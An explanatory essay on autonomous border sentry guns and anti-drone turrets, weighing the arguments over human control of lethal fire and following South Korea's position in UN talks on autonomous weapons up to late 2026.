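In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog for a vehicle-mounted system that defends troops against drones. The first prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot. The turret aims a 7.62 mm machine gun with an effective range of 800 m. Its software finds and tracks a target and presents it to an operator, who must approve the shot. The system's appeal is its price. The maker claims a cost per kill as low as $10, while some of the interceptor missiles American forces have fired at Iranian drones cost around $4 million, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026).

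Allen Control Systems markets the Bullfrog against drones, but its footage shows the turret switching to ground targets. The company told the technology site The Register that the turret has "robust software protections" against attacking people without human oversight. An inspector would have the same trouble with those protections as with DoDAAM's password. According to Tangermann, Brice Cooper, the company's chief strategy officer, had earlier told Wired that the system was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs. Park had made a similar point about DoDAAM's customers.

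Drones give a human operator less time to decide whether to fire than intruders on foot do. A drone at 100 km/h crosses the Bullfrog's effective range in about half a minute, and a swarm would leave even less time for each target. A commander facing such an attack would have a strong reason to let the gun fire unless someone stopped it.

Published accounts disagree about whether the Bullfrog works this way. Mathews (2025), in Fortune, and TechSpot both describe a turret that aims so that a human can shoot. But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls it fully autonomous with a human "on the loop". Sengupta may have used the term loosely, or the company may offer different arrangements to different customers.

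The two buyers in Sengupta's title are DoDAAM's home country and its best-documented export customer. Axios (2025) reports that Allen Control Systems announced the deal in November 2025 but would not disclose the number of turrets or the price. Sengupta reports that the contract covers operator training, technical assistance and maintenance, but does not say which firing mode either country will use.

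## What critics and defenders say the guns show

Critics of autonomous weapons present the South Korean guns as an early sign of machines taking over the decision to kill. Among defenders, Velez-Green argues that a sentry gun able to fire on its own would make another Korean war less likely. Much of the disagreement depends on who walks into the DMZ and how long a guard has to decide whether to shoot them.

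### How the guns became examples

The best-known early use of Samsung's gun as an example was cautious. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. Human Rights Watch captioned its photograph of the SGR-1 "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that fires if a human gives the command. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" and named South Korea among the countries involved in developing precursors. In its summary of the report, the robotics news site Robohub also listed the Korean sentries among technologies that wait for human permission before engaging.

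Human Rights Watch had a reason to be careful, because it wanted a pre-emptive ban, which is easier to argue for if no army has the weapon yet. Steve Goose, who ran its arms division, said in the release that countries would be harder to persuade once they had invested in killer robots. Campaigners who want to show that the danger has already arrived have the opposite incentive. In 2012, some press coverage was already describing Samsung's sentry as perhaps the closest thing to the Terminator.

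Velez-Green opens his 2015 essay by describing the SGR-A1 as able to "autonomously identify and destroy targets", and he cites "reliable reports" that it can work with a human on the loop. He is more candid than most writers on the gun, because he then sets out Samsung's denials and admits the matter is uncertain. But the rest of his essay defends an on-the-loop version that may never have existed.

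*Killer Robots and South Korea*, a 2020 factsheet from the peace campaign Korea Peace Now, also mentions both accounts but supports the claim that the guns could fire on their own. Its evidence largely overlaps with Velez-Green's, since its links include Lin and colleagues' report and articles from The Atlantic, the BBC and The Verge, all of which Velez-Green had already cited.

The factsheet also cites a 2018 boycott as criticism of "such technology". More than 50 scholars called for the boycott over concerns that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) was developing autonomous weapons. Their complaint was about the university's research, so it provides no further evidence about the guns.

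By 2026 the public argument had largely shifted to drones. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) covers a week of diplomacy on autonomous weapons without mentioning the Korean guns. It cites activists who say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been deployed in a few conflict zones.

### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch's main legal objection is that machines cannot tell civilians from people who may lawfully be attacked. The laws of war require soldiers to make that distinction, and to hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. In the release, which Nanowerk (2012) republished with a picture of the SGR-1, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that autonomous weapons could do neither adequately. For a gun that shoots at one person in an empty field, telling people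 apart matters much more than weighing civilian harm, and DoDAAM has conceded that its gun cannot distinguish friend from foe.

Korea Peace Now adds that people could program biases into the weapons, such as targeting someone for their skin colour or the way they dress. DoDAAM's plan to recognise uniforms would have relied on dress.

Critics also think a human guard offers protection that no sensor can. According to *Losing Humanity report*, a summary by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a ban, Human Rights Watch warned that machines lack the human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians. A conscript who sees a starving teenager at the fence can hold his fire even if his orders allow him to shoot. But guards also feel fear and want revenge, and Velez-Green counts the robot's lack of emotion in its favour. Settling this for the DMZ would require figures on how often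 its guards have shot someone they should have spared.

Another concern is who would be responsible if a gun fired by itself at a South Korean patrol. When an operator orders a shot, investigators know whom to question first, but in this case the blame could fall on the soldier supervising the gun, the commander who switched on automatic firing, the engineers who wrote the software or the officials who accepted the weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that difficulty in assigning responsibility weakens the law's power to deter future violations.

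It is easier to hold someone responsible for what a fixed gun does than for what most autonomous weapons do, because the gun's commander knows where it points and who is likely to walk there. Someone who turned on automatic fire across a known patrol route would be plainly reckless. It would be much harder to hold anyone responsible if a gun had passed all its tests and then mistook a raised arm for a rifle. Everyone involved might have acted reasonably, and criminal law mostly punishes people for harm they intended or knowingly risked.

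The critics' broadest argument is that robots make force easier to use, because a government that risks no soldiers has less reason to hold back. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Peter Asaro co-founded, listed this concern first in its original mission statement, according to Velez-Green. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that war might stop being a last resort. Korea Peace Now fears that governments will also use the weapons outside war, in policing or border control. This concern applies fairly well to the Korean guns, since Samsung advertised the SGR-1 for airports and power plants.

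### Velez-Green's reply

Velez-Green, who wrote his essay as a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks a fixed border gun makes states less ready to fight, though he accepts that robots could make some states readier. Leaders tend to start wars when they expect to gain and have a good chance of winning, so a stronger defence makes war less attractive. South Korea's guards get tired and demoralised, and have to hold a long border with Seoul only 35 miles (56 km) to the south. A robot that raises the alarm sooner would help them. He argues that one that could also fire without waiting for permission would do more to stop waves of attackers or hit-and-run raids.

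One of his conditions is that defensive robots be stationary and short-ranged, so that nobody could use them for conquest. States should also agree on proper uses, ways to verify them and penalties for violators, and an operator should be able to disable the gun by remote signal or by hand. He would allow automatic firing only in places that civilians do not enter, and says it would do more harm than good on the US-Mexican border.

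He is right that the usual worry that robotic weapons make it easier to go to war applies poorly to a gun that cannot move and has a range of only 800 m. But he probably overestimates how well the gun would deter an attack. An army planning to invade South Korea would bring artillery, which could destroy a fixed gun before any infantry came within its range.

His account of deterrence is also in tension with his account of Samsung's denials. Automatic firing could deter North Korea only if its planners believed the guns were capable of it, yet he argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to it. The planners would have had only rumours and foreign press reports to go on. Cautious planners might have assumed the worst, so some deterrent effect could have remained, but every official denial would have weakened it.

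### May everyone in the DMZ be treated as an enemy?

Velez-Green answers the discrimination argument by saying that the DMZ contains nobody a gun could mistake for an enemy. He writes that it has no civilians, that most North Korean refugees travel around it through China, Laos and Thailand, and that Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the gun to identify any human there as an enemy.

The claim about civilians is wrong as stated, because Daeseong-dong, a South Korean farming village, lies inside the southern half of the zone. This alone does not defeat his argument, since the army could keep automatic guns away from one village. South Korea's own foot patrols are a bigger problem. A gun that treated every human as an enemy would shoot them too, unless someone switched it off for each patrol or the soldiers carried identifying transmitters. Transmitters can fail, and an infiltrator can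 steal one.

Most refugees do not cross the DMZ, but some do. In October 2012, a month before Human Rights Watch published its report, a North Korean soldier got over the fences near the eastern end of the border and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. In November 2017, another ran across the line at the truce village of Panmunjom while North Korean soldiers shot at him. South Korean soldiers crawled out and dragged him to safety.

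Such crossings are rare, but so are attacks. Whether it is reasonable to presume that a stranger is hostile depends on what share of the people walking south are hostile. That share may be quite low in peacetime and would be very high during an invasion. Velez-Green's rule is therefore most reasonable in a war, but a sentry gun would be used almost entirely during an armed peace.

The South may not want to kill even a North Korean soldier on duty. In June 2024, groups of North Korean soldiers working in the zone crossed the line several times, apparently by mistake. Southern troops broadcast warnings and fired warning shots, and the soldiers went back. Engineers could program a gun to give the same warnings, but they would also have to decide in advance what it should do if a man with a pickaxe kept walking. A wrong choice could start the kind of clash Velez-Green wants the gun to prevent.

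He does credit the SGR-A1 with recognising surrender, such as when someone drops a weapon and raises both hands. A gun that fired automatically would need that ability, because the laws of war protect enemies who clearly surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. For a defector like the one in 2012, the software would have to detect two raised hands in the dark, perhaps through rain or leaves, and the man might be holding on to the fence with one of them. He might also miss the challenge, since sound from a loudspeaker takes more than two seconds to travel 800 m and wind can drown it out.

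The soldier who defected at Panmunjom would have been even harder for such software to recognize, because he sprinted towards the South and then lay wounded, without ever making a gesture it could detect. The South Koreans understood what he was doing because they could see North Korean soldiers shooting at him.

A designer could program the gun to hold its fire whenever the identification of a target was uncertain. That would match the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which South Korea has joined and which requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. But Velez-Green describes programming based on the opposite presumption, and a gun that held its fire in every unclear case would lose much of the speed he values.

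Defenders could reply that the DMZ is full of land mines, which kill patrols, defectors and invaders alike. Even a gun that recognised only half of all surrenders would discriminate better than a mine. This is a good argument for replacing mines with guns, but if South Korea kept the mines too, the guns would endanger people who had got past the mines.

### Is a human too slow?

Velez-Green also argues that operators who must approve each shot could not keep up with a fast attack. With an assumed running speed of 3 m/s and decision time of 20 seconds per attacker, he would be right about an attack by 20 people. Starting at the edge of the gun's 800 m range, they would reach it in about 267 seconds. The operator could deal with only 13 of them in that time, so seven would get through. The thirteenth decision would come when the runners were only 20 m from the gun.

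The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Two operators who shared the targets could make 26 decisions, enough for all 20 attackers. An operator could also begin before anyone came within range. If the sensors recognise people at 1.9 km by day, as South Korea's Commerce Ministry claimed, one operator has 633 seconds and can make 31 decisions. At night, when the ministry's figure is half that distance, the number falls to 15. The operator would need to recheck some early decisions, because a person might surrender in the meantime.

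An operator may not need to make a separate decision about each attacker. If twenty armed soldiers charge the fence together, the operator has one easy decision to make. The operator has to judge people one by one when they turn up in different places for unclear reasons, which is when software is most likely to be wrong.

Velez-Green imagines operators in Seoul or elsewhere who each watch several guns, so simultaneous intrusions could overwhelm them more easily. South Korea could fix this by assigning more operators. A continuous line of about 140 guns, with one operator per gun in three shifts, would require 420 people. Even if hills and forests multiplied the number of guns by ten, the operators would still be a small fraction of South Korea's troops.

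A sniper supports Velez-Green's argument better. A sniper who fires and takes cover within five seconds will be gone before an operator finishes a 20-second decision, and extra operators do not shorten that decision. The sniper has also shown hostile intent by shooting, so there is less doubt about whether he is a lawful target.

Automatic fire helps against a sniper only if the gun can find him. Samsung's software searches for human shapes, and a sniper tries to hide his. He may also be more than 800 m away. If he is shooting at a robot whose operator sits in a distant bunker, waiting to fire back puts only the machine at risk. The case for firing back instantly is much stronger when South Korean soldiers are near the gun.

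A human on the loop, who can stop the gun but need not approve each shot, can still be too slow. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a target and the gun fires after two, the operator can stop it only after the first shots. Velez-Green concedes that the first innocent victims might die but argues that the operator would prevent many more deaths. That is plausible for a single mistake on a quiet night, but in an attack with 20 targets, an operator too slow to approve each shot would also be too slow to veto the wrong ones.

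Automatic firing seems easiest to defend as an emergency setting that a commander would switch on once an attack was under way and the patrols were back behind the fence. It is much harder to justify as the normal setting on a border where most alarms are false.

### South Korea's position at the United Nations

In 2019 South Korea's government acknowledged the "potentially grave challenges" of autonomous weapons and promised to help develop "realistic international norms" in the long term, according to Korea Peace Now. South Korea was not among the 30 countries that had called for a ban by May 2020.

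The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. In a November 2024 working paper, the Republic of Korea (2024) called the treaty's group of government experts the most appropriate forum. It also praised the chair's "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain, as "highly valuable and constructive".

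A year later the Republic of Korea (2025) again wanted the talks to stay within the CCW, but it no longer mentioned the rolling text. It urged the group to fulfil its mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". Two months earlier, 42 states had called for negotiations to begin on the basis of that text, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. Seoul may have meant those states, though it named nobody. It did not mention sentry guns or specify how much control a human should have over a weapon in either paper.

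The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons asked CCW members to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", and 163 states supported its 2026 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Voting for the 2025 text did not commit a government to a ban, so South Korea's explanations of its votes are a better guide to its policy than the votes themselves. In 2024 it joined a group of states in explaining their vote on the proposal for informal consultations, and it said it expected the resulting meeting to contribute to the CCW group's work.

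South Korea has been more active on military AI in general. It and the Netherlands lead a separate General Assembly resolution on the subject, which South Korea's deputy ambassador introduced in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5* (Kim, 2025). The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the latest version in October 2026 with 171 states in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which governments can support without deciding whether a gun may fire on its own.

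The CCW expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). In October, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean news magazine 한겨레21, reported that the draft rules had lost their wording on human control and protection. Just before the CCW's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

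Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but the conference agreed on November 21 only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for the outcome. It was close to what South Korea had asked for a year earlier, since the talks stay in the CCW and countries don't have to move quickly.

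States also disagree about whether an accord should cover guns like these. In Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador and chair of the expert group, said the controversial points included whether to cover existing defensive systems and what role a human operator must play. If states exempted existing defensive weapons, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II could fall outside the rules whatever their software allowed. South Korea would have an obvious interest in such an exemption, but it did not ask for one in either working paper.
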